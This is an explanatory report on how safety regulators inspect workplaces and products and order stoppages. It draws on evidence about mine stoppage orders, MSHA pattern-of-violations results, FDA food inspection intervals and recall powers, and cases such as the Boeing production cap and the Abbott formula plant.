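Reviewers who have pooled these studies generally find that inspections reduce injuries, but they disagree about how much. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research, summarises its 2013 review of 23 studies in *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*. The reviewers, Mischke and colleagues, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 3% to 23%, and they rated the quality of the evidence as low to very low. They also thought more frequent inspections probably do not increase compliance, but their review came nine years before the study of the mine inspection drive. They found no usable studies of orders to close a firm.

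*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) examined 43 studies. According to a summary by the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian institute where Tompa works, there was strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. The chance of a future inspection had less effect than an actual penalty. A workplace's first inspection improved compliance much more than later ones. If this holds generally, a regulator with a fixed number of visits may do better to inspect workplaces it has not yet inspected than to return often to the same ones.

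The most recent review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). Chance could explain less than 1% of the variation between the studies' results, so this average across different countries, industries and types of inspection is a poor prediction for any one inspectorate. The two newest studies, one of which used the federal OSHA lottery, gave a combined reduction of 11%. That is probably a better guide than 25%, because most of the older studies were observational and Schubert and colleagues did not assess their risk of bias.

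One study in the review suggests that part of the corrective effect may come from companies shifting violations elsewhere. Companies that had broken safety rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Schubert and colleagues could not study such effects in Germany, where violations are not public and accident insurers have not supplied anonymous data. Unless this changes, it will be difficult to tell whether Germany's 5% inspection quota reduces injuries.

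### Publicity as a partial substitute for inspections

In the federal lottery, an OSHA inspection had no detectable effect on other companies nearby. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found a large effect when OSHA publicised its inspectors' findings.

From 2009, OSHA issued a press release to local media and trade publications when a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but normally only the first would get a press release. Johnson used this cut-off to compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces, and found that a press release led them to comply better and have fewer injuries. ProSales' *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance* reported that compliance improved by 73% among nearby facilities.

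Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Inspections cost $3,400 each in the lottery study, so 210 would cost about $700,000. But publicity cannot replace inspections altogether, because an inspector first has to find violations serious enough to report. The estimate also applies to cases near the $40,000 threshold, and press releases might lose some of their effect if OSHA issued them for every minor violation.

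Employers seem to have improved compliance mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers, such as demands for higher pay or resignations. The American Economic Association pointed out in an article on the research that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might make press releases less effective.

### Do unions strengthen inspections?

Unions can request inspections, and their representatives can show inspectors hazards that an outsider might miss. *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?* (Morantz 2011) compared union and non-union underground coal mines between 1995 and 2009. MSHA inspected union mines more often, for longer and more intensively, and imposed higher average fines for non-trivial violations. An earlier study by David Weil, which Morantz summarises, found the same pattern in the early 1980s, and also found that inspectors gave union mines less time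 to fix violations.

Union mines also have fewer deaths and serious injuries, but stricter enforcement does not seem to be the main reason. The differences in enforcement shrank sharply as mines got larger, while the safety advantage of union mines was clearest at large ones. Unions probably also improve safety in ways that do not involve inspectors, such as supporting workers who report a hazard to management.

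Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries more at non-union factories than at union ones, perhaps because unions had already got the worst hazards fixed. A regulator that relies heavily on complaints may therefore send too many inspectors to unionised workplaces and too few to non-union ones.

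## How workplace stoppage orders work and what they achieve

Steeper fines may have changed little in US mines after April 2007 because operators already had more to lose from a stoppage than from a fine. If so, the power to stop work matters a great deal, yet researchers have studied it far less than inspections or fines. The laws are well documented, and they differ by country in how quickly an inspector can act and how much evidence the inspector needs.

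### Who can stop work

Under Article 13 of the ILO's 1947 Convention, inspectors who find imminent danger can order measures "with immediate executory force" themselves or, where the legal system does not allow this, apply to another authority for such an order. British inspectors and American mine inspectors issue their own orders. OSHA, which covers most other American workplaces, must ask a federal court for an injunction.

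| | US mines, imminent danger | US mines, violations | British prohibition notice | OSHA injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Mine inspector | Mine inspector | Inspector | Federal judge |
| Test | Death or serious harm is likely enough before a repair | A violation is unrepaired, repeated through carelessness or part of a pattern | Risk of serious personal injury | Death or serious harm is likely enough before ordinary enforcement can remove the danger |
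| Speed | At once | At once, but only after an earlier citation or notice | At once, or on a date in the notice | After a court application |
| Area | Wherever the danger extends | Area affected by the violation | The activity named in the notice | Whatever the judge specifies |
| Does an appeal suspend it? | No, and no court may suspend it for the time being | Not automatically, but a tribunal can | Only if a tribunal agrees | Only if a court agrees |
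| How it ends | An inspector finds the danger and its causes gone | An inspector finds the violation repaired | The employer fixes the problem, or a tribunal cancels the notice | The judge lifts it or it expires |

OSHA needs a court order to stop work, and this matters most for short-lived hazards, such as an unsupported trench that workers fill in before a judge can act. Until a judge acts, the inspector can only warn the workers and the employer, so OSHA relies heavily on persuading employers to remove the danger.

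In a US mine, a stoppage order requires everyone to leave the affected area except the people needed to fix the problem, public officials, and miners' representatives and their advisers. An operator who knowingly defies the order risks a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in prison for a first conviction.

### What counts as imminent danger

The U.S. *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* defines imminent danger as a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before it can be corrected. The condition or practice does not have to break any rule, so an order on this ground is an immediate-danger order, a stoppage order that depends on the threat alone.

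Suppose an inspector finds a cracked slab of rock hanging over a passage that miners use every few minutes, and a crew would need three hours to bolt it in place. Nobody can tell whether the slab will fall in that time, so the inspector has to judge whether it could reasonably be expected to fall on someone if miners keep walking underneath. If so, the inspector clears the passage and lets in only the bolting crew. The same slab over a passage that nobody enters would not justify a stoppage order, because it threatens no one.

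The definition works less well for slow hazards. Breathing silica dust can kill, but usually only after years, and a mine can normally control its dust much sooner. American mine law therefore treats dust separately. The inspector sets a deadline for bringing the dust below the legal limit, and stops work if the operator misses the deadline without good reason for an extension.

The British test has no such time limit. By the end of May 2026, inspectors had ordered four companies to stop working with engineered stone because they were not protecting workers from silica dust, according to HSE's *Businesses ordered to stop work with engineered stone after failing safety inspections*. HSE also issued its first prohibition notice against a provider of occupational health checks. The provider's staff were untrained and unsupervised, so they could have missed early signs of asthma or hearing loss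 in workers exposed to wood dust and noise. The provider had not created the dust or the noise, and it would be hard to issue a stoppage order against such a firm under the American definition.

### Stopping work because of violations

Mine inspectors can also stop work when nobody is in imminent danger. In the simplest case, an inspector cites a violation and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the inspector returns to find it only partly fixed and sees no reason to allow more time, they order everyone out of the area.

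A second ground is "unwarrantable failure", roughly a violation involving worse than ordinary carelessness. Suppose an inspector finds coal dust piled up beside a conveyor belt on 3 March, and the foreman has known about it for days. If the violation could contribute significantly to a hazard, the inspector records an unwarrantable failure in the citation, but work continues. If an inspector finds another unwarrantable failure of any kind by 1 June, 90 days later, work in the affected area must stop. After that, every similar violation brings an immediate stoppage, and this rule applies until an inspection of the mine finds no such violations.

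The strongest sanction is for a pattern of violations. Once MSHA notifies a mine that it has such a pattern, any "significant and substantial" violation within 90 days (one reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness, called a serious violation below) leads to a stoppage order. After the first order, each further serious violation stops work in the affected area, even if the operator was not especially careless. The sanction ends when the mine goes 90 days without an order or when inspectors check the entire mine and find no serious violations.

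MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) gives two sets of criteria for identifying a mine with such a pattern. The first requires at least 100 serious violations in 12 months and at least 40 "elevated" citations and orders, which are those issued for unrepaired violations, unwarrantable failures, untrained miners or imminent danger. The second requires at least 50 serious violations, frequent elevated citations and orders, injuries more severe than the average for similar mines, and either a high rate of serious violations or a high share involving gross negligence.

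These thresholds largely exclude small mines. The average US mine had 41 hours of inspection in fiscal year 2025, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). Inspectors would have to find more than one serious violation an hour at such a mine to reach 50. The average coal mine had 224 hours, so the process mainly threatens large mines that inspectors already visit often.

### Who pays the idled workers

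Workers who lose wages during a stoppage have a reason to keep quiet about hazards. The Mine Act reduces this problem by making the operator pay idled miners. If an inspector closes an area two hours into an eight-hour shift, the miners sent home receive their normal pay for the other six hours. Miners on the next shift get up to four hours' pay if the area is still closed. They all keep this pay even if the operator later gets the order overturned.

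If the stoppage resulted from a violation of a safety standard, the operator owes the miners up to a week's lost wages, but only after the chance of a hearing and once the order is final. A miner without savings may still worry about a long closure. An operator who ignores an order owes the affected miners their normal pay on top of what they earn by working, which roughly doubles their wages. British safety law has no matching rule, so pay during a stoppage depends on the worker's contract and general employment law.

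Miners can also demand an immediate inspection if they reasonably believe a violation or imminent danger exists. They have to sign a written notice, but MSHA withholds their names from the operator. This protects miners less in a small crew, where the manager can probably guess who complained.

### A worker's own right to refuse

Workers can sometimes stop their own work without waiting for an inspector. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In their case, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that OSHA could protect workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help from the agency. British law also protects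 employees who leave their workplace because they reasonably believe they are in serious and imminent danger. American miners have the right to refuse unsafe work because the tribunal that hears mine cases interpreted the Mine Act's ban on retaliation to include it.

A worker's refusal is much weaker than an inspector's order. It applies only to the worker who refuses, so the foreman can ask someone else to do the job, and it does not require the employer to fix anything. The Supreme Court noted that OSHA's rule does not by itself entitle workers to pay for work they refuse.

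Protection from retaliation usually comes after the worker has been punished. A miner who loses a job has 60 days to complain, and unless the complaint is frivolous, the tribunal orders the employer to take the miner back while the case continues. MSHA sought this temporary reinstatement a record 47 times in 2012 and 26 times in 2013, according to *MSHA's Main* (2014), an account in the trade magazine ISHN of a speech by the agency's head, Joseph Main. These numbers are small for an industry with more than 300,000 workers, but that could be because retaliation is rare or because miners are afraid to complain.

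### How often inspectors use the power

MSHA's yearly statistics count stoppage orders together with some related citations as "elevated enforcement actions." MSHA recorded 1,777 of these actions in fiscal year 2025, about one for every seven mines and 2% of all citations and orders, down from 6,037 in 2010. The number of stoppages was probably lower in both years, because the count includes first citations for unwarrantable failures, which do not stop work.

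Few stoppage orders are for imminent danger. After the Upper Big Branch explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010, MSHA began surprise "impact inspections" of mines with poor records. By the end of August it had inspected 111 mines this way, according to ISHN's *MSHA announces results of 5 months of impact inspections* (2010). Inspectors issued nearly 200 stoppage orders for unwarrantable failures and eight for imminent danger.

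British inspectors issued about 1,200 prohibition notices in the year to March 2025, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025). HSE completed about 13,200 inspections that year, or roughly nine notices per 100 inspections, though one site can receive several notices and some follow an accident. The law firm DAC Beachcroft noted that inspectors had issued about 1,800 notices the year before. Dangerous work is unlikely to have fallen by a third in a year, so the drop probably reflects changes in what inspectors did more than changes in safety.

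### The results MSHA published

Although Congress created the pattern process in 1977, no mine received a pattern notice until 2011, partly because MSHA counted only violations the operator could no longer contest. Operators could therefore avoid a notice by contesting their citations. MSHA already warned mines that were close to a pattern notice, and in 2010 it reformed how it chose which ones to warn. In 2013 it dropped the warnings and began counting contested violations too.

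The first results looked impressive. Schmidt's *Industry, MSHA both helping safety improve* reported Main's figures for 14 mines that MSHA had warned in 2010. Their rate of serious violations had fallen by 38%, their rate of injuries that caused lost working time by 39%, and orders for unwarrantable failures by 60%.

MSHA later reported larger declines for a growing group of mines, including some that had received a pattern notice. The latest figures come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *No mines eligible for a Pattern of Violations, MSHA screening shows*. The "all mines" columns below use MSHA's yearly statistics to show how much the whole industry had changed since 2010.

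| Results published for | Serious violations, warned mines | Serious violations, all mines | Lost-time injury rate, warned mines | Lost-time injury rate, all mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | −38% | −17% | −39% | −6% |
| End of 2013 | −59% | −45% | −44% | −13% |
| October 2014 | −62% | −46% | −48% | −11% |
| June 2016 (all mines to 2015) | −66% | −51% | −55% | −15% |

Much of the fall in serious violations at the mines MSHA warned also occurred across the industry. The comparison is rough because the national figures are counts of violations, some mines closed, and MSHA warned some of the mines well after 2010. The threat of a pattern notice may also have improved mines that never received a warning, so the national trend may include part of the policy's effect. The gap between warned mines and the industry is larger for injuries, at 33 percentage points in the first year.

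But MSHA chose these mines because of their bad records, so their injuries would probably have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. The agency compared each mine's results with those from the six months before it acted, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *MSHA chief*. If many equally dangerous mines average ten lost-time injuries a year and MSHA warns only those with more than ten, the warned mines will average 13 by chance. They will return to an average of ten the next year, a fall of 23%, even if the warnings have no effect.

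If chance accounted for a fall of 23% and the national trend for 6%, the warnings would only need to account for a further fall of about 16% to reach the 39% that MSHA reported. The effect of chance could be smaller, because real mines differ in how dangerous they are, or larger, because MSHA looked for mines that were bad in several ways at once. With only 14 mines, any estimate is imprecise.

MSHA's impact inspections provide a slightly better comparison, because the agency also chose those mines for their poor records. Lost-time injuries at these mines fell by 18% in the first results and by 13% in results through the end of 2013. The declines were larger at the warned mines, which suggests that the pattern process had an additional effect. But the warned mines may have had worse records to begin with, and some mines were probably in both groups.

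The injury figures also come from the operators. Since above-average injuries are one of the criteria for a pattern notice, a manager can make a notice less likely by preventing injuries or by not reporting them. Violation figures are harder for an operator to manipulate because inspectors record them, but inspectors have to judge whether each violation is serious. An inspector who knows that a serious violation will stop work may judge borderline cases differently.

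Even a genuine improvement would not show what stoppage orders achieve. Most of the mines in the early results had received only a warning. They had a strong reason to avoid future stoppages, but they also got more attention from inspectors, and many drew up plans to improve safety. The published figures cannot be used to separate the effects of these three things.

### Mines that stayed dangerous

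Some mines were slow to comply despite repeated stoppage orders. Two Louisiana sites received pattern notices, Morton Salt's salt mine in December 2022 and an alumina plant at Gramercy in July 2023. By January 2025, MSHA had issued 96 stoppage orders at the mine and 106 at the plant, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor releases 2nd Pattern of Violations screening in 2024*. A single inspection led to 23 of the plant's orders. An order that closes only one area until a repair is made may cost a large operator fairly little. MSHA released the salt mine from pattern status in April 2025, after 28 months, because of what the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) described as significant and sustained improvements.

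A prohibition notice can stop a dangerous activity at one site without changing how the company manages its other sites. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) served nine enforcement notices, five of them prohibition notices, at one of Nofax Enterprises' London sites, and then found systemic failings at the company's other sites. In March 2025, a court ordered the company to pay about £89,000.

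None of about 12,000 American mines met the criteria for a pattern of violations notice in fiscal year 2026, and no mine had received one for three years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026). MSHA treats similar results in earlier years as a sign of success. Operators can check an online calculator each month and fix hazards before they reach the threshold, which is the intended effect. But inspectors are also recording far fewer serious violations than in 2010, and because the thresholds are fixed numbers, mines would also stay below them if inspectors had begun classifying fewer violations as serious. *Mining watchdog restricts public access to inspection data* (DiGiacomo-Rapp and Northey, January 2026) reported that MSHA had stopped publishing data on its targeted inspections of repeat violators, which makes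 it harder for outsiders to check the cause.

### How little the other evidence adds

There is very little evidence on what stoppage orders prevent. The 2013 Cochrane review found no usable studies of orders to close a firm. Kniesner and Leeth included stoppage orders among their measures of enforcement in coal mines and found no clear effect on injuries, but the threat of a stoppage barely varied between those mines. The stronger studies of OSHA inspections are of little help because OSHA's inspectors cannot order stoppages.

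HSE publishes counts of prohibition notices and details of individual cases, which do not show what would have happened without the notices. It also reports that 77% of employers and others responsible for safety took action after a visit, but this figure covers all visits, including those that ended with advice. The effect of stop-work orders on building sites is also hard to measure, because the site changes every week and the dangerous job may be over before a researcher can compare injuries before and after the order.

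A promising way to measure how stoppage orders affect injuries is to use differences between inspectors. If one inspector stops work twice as often as another in similar conditions, and the agency assigns them to sites more or less at random, researchers could compare later injuries at their sites. They would have to allow for strict inspectors also finding more hazards and proposing more fines. Comparing mines just above and just below the threshold for a pattern notice would not give a reliable answer, because very few mines come close to the threshold and the online calculator helps managers stay just below it.

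The case for stoppage orders therefore rests mainly on how they work. If the slab falls on an empty passage, no statistics are needed to show that the order prevented an injury. No one knows how often inspectors stop work that would have caused an injury, or how much the prospect of an order makes other managers more careful.

### Mistaken orders, small firms and slow appeals

Employers have long objected that one official can close a business on a judgement that may be wrong. In *Inspections and Investigations*, Morrison (1973), who worked for the Kennecott Copper Corporation, called the federal mine inspector "probably the most formidable government official" a mine operator had ever dealt with. Morrison complained that the operator seemed to bear all the losses from an order, even an improper one, and risked prison by resisting it.

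Congress addressed part of this complaint in 1977 by creating the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, and telling it to speed up appeals against stoppage orders. An inspector who finds imminent danger has to describe the danger and the closed area in detail. The tribunal can temporarily suspend an order based on violations if the operator is likely to win the appeal and miners would be no less safe. But neither the tribunal nor the courts can temporarily suspend an imminent-danger order, and the Act gives operators no compensation for a mistaken one.

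British employers who appeal a prohibition notice can use evidence that emerges after the inspection. An inspector served a notice on Chevron because the stairs to the helicopter deck of a North Sea platform looked dangerously corroded, but later tests found the metal strong enough. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a tribunal could take such tests into account and cancel the notice. The inspector may still have been right to act on what was visible that day, since waiting months for test results would have defeated the purpose of the power.

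Stoppage orders can be especially costly for small firms. American regulators consider the size of a business when they set a fine, but the cost of a stoppage depends on how much of the business has to stop. A large mine can move a crew to another tunnel while it repairs one, but a mine with a single tunnel may lose all its income. The 1952 coal mine law exempted mines with fewer than 15 workers, but Congress removed the exemption in 1966. A falling slab is just as dangerous in a small mine, but regulators can reduce the cost of an order without leaving workers exposed by limiting it to the affected area and sending an inspector back promptly.

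Prompt appeals matter for the same reason, and operators do not always get them. At the end of 2010, about 89,000 contested citations and orders were awaiting a decision. MSHA and government lawyers had reduced the backlog to about 31,000 by the end of 2013. A lapse in government funding stopped the tribunal's judges from working for 43 days from October 2025, and FMSHRC announced another closure from 31 January 2026. An operator under a mistaken immediate-danger order during those weeks could ask MSHA to lift it but could not get a hearing.

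Letting appeals suspend enforcement also risks leaving people in danger for longer. Cambridgeshire County Council appealed against HSE's enforcement action instead of dealing with the dangers of a busway where buses run at speed close to pedestrians and cyclists. More people died or suffered life-changing injuries in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions*. The council received a £6 million fine in April 2025.

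## Inspection intervals and stop powers in product safety

A workplace stoppage order protects people by keeping them away from a hazard. It can't do this for contaminated peanut butter, which may be in a distant kitchen before anyone notices a problem. Suppose a plant ships 50,000 jars a day, and an inspector discovers salmonella contamination that began 20 days earlier. A million jars have left the plant, customers have eaten 600,000 of them, and one jar in 10,000 makes somebody ill. Closing the plant will prevent five illnesses for each day of production it stops. A recall that recovers half of the 400,000 uneaten jars will prevent another 20. Neither measure helps the 60 people who are already ill, and if they live in 30 states, their doctors may never connect the cases.

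Product regulators can hold or recall a product, or halt or slow production at the plant. They can also withdraw a licence or registration that the company needs to sell anything.

### Inspection intervals for American food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80% of the country's food supply. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 set the agency's minimum inspection requirements, now codified in the U.S. Code under *Targeting of inspection resources for domestic facilities, foreign facilities*. The FDA must inspect each high-risk domestic facility at least once every three years and every other domestic facility at least once every five. A 2022 law requires yearly inspections of infant formula plants.

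A facility is high-risk if it has had a recent recall, outbreak or serious violation, or if it makes a risky type of food. According to the FDA, a facility that is high-risk because of the food it makes moves to the five-year interval after two clean inspections in a row. This resembles Harrington's model, in which firms that comply are inspected less often.

The FDA misses many of these deadlines. The figures below come from *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), a review by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department.

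| | High-risk facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number | about 22,000 | about 53,000 |
| Inspections needed each year | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| Facilities the FDA inspects in an average year | 4,326 | 5,913 |
| Share that missed the legal deadline | 26% | 34% |

Closing the gap would cost about $160 million a year, roughly what the FDA spent on all its domestic food inspections in 2023. This estimate covers the missing 3,000 high-risk inspections and 5,000 others, at an average of $28,600 for each high-risk facility and $14,900 for each of the rest. Those averages come from *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The true cost may be lower, because the FDA's 2023 spending works out to only about $15,400 per facility inspected.

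GAO's figures look worse than the inspector general's. In fiscal year 2021, the FDA missed 49% of the high-risk facilities that were due for inspection and nearly 74% of the others. GAO added overdue facilities to each new year's total, so a facility that waits three extra years can count as a miss three times. The inspector general checked only whether facilities that had operated continuously were inspected within the legal interval.

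The FDA nearly met its domestic inspection targets in 2018 and 2019, but it counts attempted inspections towards them. Nearly one in three of the domestic inspections it has counted since 2018 were visits that inspectors could not complete, often because the facility was closed, a problem US mine inspectors also had with idle quarries. Of 8,732 food facilities that were seasonal or temporarily closed when inspectors visited, 88% had still not had a completed inspection by the end of 2023. By June 2026, GAO was satisfied that the FDA had adopted better procedures for checking that a facility is open before an unannounced visit.

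The FDA has fallen much further behind on foreign food. Congress told it to inspect 600 foreign facilities in the first year and to double the number in each of the next five, reaching 19,200 a year. The FDA averaged 917 a year from 2018 to 2023 and never managed more than 1,727. At that average rate, each of the roughly 125,000 foreign facilities would be inspected about once every 136 years on average. A target this far out of reach puts little pressure on an agency, because missing it by 90% looks hardly better than missing it by 95%. In 2023 the FDA calculated that 4,695 foreign inspections a year would be best, but it did not send this analysis to Congress or use it in planning. ProPublica found that foreign inspections fell to historic lows in 2025, which current and former officials blamed on staff cuts.

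Inspectors are also reporting fewer serious problems in American facilities. They found significant violations at 614 facilities in 2004 and at 56 in 2023. The number of inspections fell too, but the share of inspected facilities with significant violations still dropped from 1.8% in 2017 to 0.6% in 2023. The inspector general advised the FDA to find out why the share fell, since food may have become safer or inspectors less strict. The FDA did not return to the facility within six months after 91% of the significant violations. Inspectors found listeria, a bacterium that can kill, at one Florida facility in four inspections in a row.

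Nobody knows how much illness the inspection intervals prevent. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2026), the FDA has no process for assessing whether its main food safety rules reduce illness, and officials said they had prioritized issuing the rules.

### What the FDA can stop

The Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* (2014) describes the FDA's three main stop powers over food, all of which the agency can use without going to court first.

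| | Detention | Suspension of registration | Mandatory recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Movement of food that an inspector finds on site | All sales of food from the facility | Distribution of one food, followed by its recall |
| Test | Reason to believe the food breaks rules on contamination or labelling | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm, for which the facility is responsible | Reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or has an undeclared allergen, and will cause death or serious harm |
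| First step | Inspector orders the detention | FDA orders the suspension | FDA must offer the company a voluntary recall |
| Chance to object | Appeal within two days for perishable food, four for other food | Hearing within two business days | Hearing within two days |
| How long it lasts | Up to 30 days, while the FDA seeks a court seizure | Until the FDA reinstates the facility | Until the recall is complete |

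Suspending a food facility's registration is the closest equivalent to an immediate-danger order in a mine. The FDA first used this power in November 2012, against the peanut butter maker Sunland. The company had disregarded positive tests for salmonella and shipped at least one batch whose salmonella matched the outbreak strain, according to FDA Law Blog's *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a Food Facility's Registration*. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Suspends Sunland Inc.'s Food Facility Registration* (2012) reported that the order took effect as soon as Sunland received it and barred the sale of any food from the plant.

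Before 2011, the FDA had to persuade a company to recall food or get a court order. It can now order a recall itself, but rarely does. It used this power three times in its first eight years, according to Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021), and FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* records no use in fiscal year 2024. Orders may be rare because companies recall food voluntarily, knowing an order would follow, or because the agency is reluctant to issue one. The agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily, and more people can become ill if the company stalls. In the peanut butter example, two days of negotiation would put another 100,000 jars on sale, enough to make about ten more people ill.

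### Medicines and meat

Until 2012, federal law required the FDA to inspect every drug factory in the United States at least once every two years. Congress then replaced this rule with a risk-based schedule, and the FDA later called the old interval "outdated and unnecessary", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The FDA now ranks more than 4,000 drug factories by risk and inspects as many of the riskiest as its staff can manage. It made about 1,700 inspections in fiscal year 2019 but only 1,065 in 2023, partly because it had lost investigators, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). One advantage of the new system is that it includes foreign factories, which now make up 58% of those supplying the US market. The two-year rule applied only to American factories. The FDA also inspects some factories before it approves a new drug. The company then has a strong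 reason to fix problems quickly, because it cannot sell the drug until it is approved.

The FDA still combines targeting with a minimum inspection frequency. RAPS reported that FDA policy treats an inspection as mandatory if a factory has never had one or has gone five years without one. The five-year limit is only agency policy, so the FDA does not break the law when it misses it.

Meat plants have by far the most frequent inspections. By law they cannot operate without government inspectors, who check every carcass at a slaughterhouse and normally visit a processing plant at least once per shift. A plant can sell only meat that carries the official mark of inspection, so the Department of Agriculture can stop sales by withholding the mark or suspending its inspectors' work. When the department has to give notice first, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires it to explain its reasons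 and give the plant three business days to respond. A plant can also appeal.

This system makes it hard to cut inspections quietly. If the FDA loses inspectors, food companies keep operating, but if meat inspectors stay home, the plants have to close. When automatic budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home in 2013, the industry lobbied for them and Congress quickly provided the money. The constant presence of inspectors does not guarantee safety, though, as the deadly 2024 listeria outbreak from a Boar's Head meat plant showed.

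### Surprise, tiredness and familiarity

Restaurants provide useful evidence on the timing of inspections because local inspectors visit them often and score them on a common scale. In Las Vegas, an inspector may visit several food businesses at one location in a row. The first has no warning, but staff at the others can find out that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared how the same businesses did when they were inspected first and when they were inspected later.

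The published version, *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2021), found that surprise inspections led to 21% more demerits and 31% more critical violations. Inspectors therefore recorded almost a quarter fewer critical violations when a business expected them. If staff corrected those violations in the short time before the inspector arrived, the problems were easy to fix, and managers had left them until they expected a visit. The study compared each business with itself, so the result cannot come from inspectors visiting the dirtiest kitchens first.

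Inspectors may also be more alert on their first visit of the day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, examined thousands of food-safety inspections to see how an inspector's schedule affects the results. Inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.1% fewer when a visit might keep them at work late, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. A restaurant inspected third instead of first would therefore have about 6% fewer violations on record. That could account for part of the difference in Las Vegas, but probably not most of it.

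Inspectors also cite more violations right after visiting a place with poor compliance, so two equally clean kitchens can get different scores on the same day. An agency could reduce the harm from tiredness at almost no cost by inspecting the riskiest sites first each day. A regulator under pressure to meet a quota might increase that harm by adding visits at the end of the day, when inspectors find fewer violations.

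Rotating inspectors also helps. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. They attribute the difference to inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit, and to restaurants learning what their usual inspector cares about. If this also happens elsewhere, meat plants are particularly exposed, since they may see the same inspectors every day. But rotation has a drawback, because a long-serving inspector knows a plant's history and can notice slow changes.

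All three studies counted violations, not illnesses. They are good evidence that timing changes what inspectors record, but they cannot show how many cases of food poisoning better inspection schedules would prevent.

### Stopping aircraft by degrees

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight, but nobody died. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded 171 aircraft of the same design until airlines had inspected them. Less than three weeks later it approved an inspection procedure and allowed aircraft that passed to return to service.

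The grounding applied to the aircraft already in use, not to the factory that had delivered one with bolts missing. Closing the factory would have delayed deliveries to airlines around the world and left suppliers without orders. The FAA instead barred Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX family beyond 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the production lines. In October 2025 it let Boeing raise the rate to 42 a month.

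A production cap is a partial stoppage order that the regulator can adjust. It suits problems such as poor quality control, which one repair won't fix and faster production may worsen. A cap also costs the manufacturer less than a full stoppage. If a manufacturer earns $5 million from each aircraft and could build four more a month without the cap, the cap costs it $20 million a month, while closing a line that builds 38 a month would cost $190 million. Because the loss is smaller, a regulator can credibly threaten a cap and keep it in place for longer, which makes it useful in the kind of enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

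The cap on Boeing's production probably cost the company little at first, because its own production problems and a strike usually kept output below 38 of these aircraft a month for over a year. Boeing may have improved because of the cap, the extra inspectors, the publicity or pressure from its customers, and one case is not enough to separate these causes.

### When closing a plant is also dangerous

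Abbott's infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan, produced perhaps a fifth of the American supply. In February 2022, Abbott recalled formula and stopped production there after several infants fell ill and FDA inspectors found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill babies, in the plant. The plant reopened in June under a court-approved agreement, but a flood soon closed it again for several weeks. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Inspections Face Overhaul* called the resulting formula shortages a national crisis.

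The basic rule is to stop work when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected harm of stopping. In most factories stopping loses money, but here it also put other infants at risk. Suppose a plant feeds 500,000 infants, and contamination would seriously harm four of them over the next few months. If a shortage seriously harms one infant in 100,000, closing the plant would harm five, one more than leaving it open. If other suppliers can replace 90% of the missing formula, closing it would harm only 0.5 infants on average, and the regulator should close it. These numbers are invented, but they show that the right decision can depend on the other suppliers as much as on conditions in the plant.

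A regulator can prepare for this problem by encouraging spare capacity, arranging emergency imports and reopening a plant in stages. It can also inspect earlier, when a small repair may be enough. A whistleblower sent the FDA a complaint about the Sturgis plant in October 2021, but the inspection that led to the closure didn't begin until the end of January 2022. The yearly inspections that Congress now requires should help if the FDA can carry them out. CBS News reported after the inspector general's 2025 review that about 40% of the investigator posts in the group responsible for formula plants were vacant.

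### European checks on products already on sale

The European Union relies mainly on checks after sale for ordinary consumer products. A toaster manufacturer does not need a licence or a visit from an inspector before it sells its products. A 2019 regulation requires national authorities to check products on an "adequate scale" and choose them by risk, but it sets no general inspection interval for factories.

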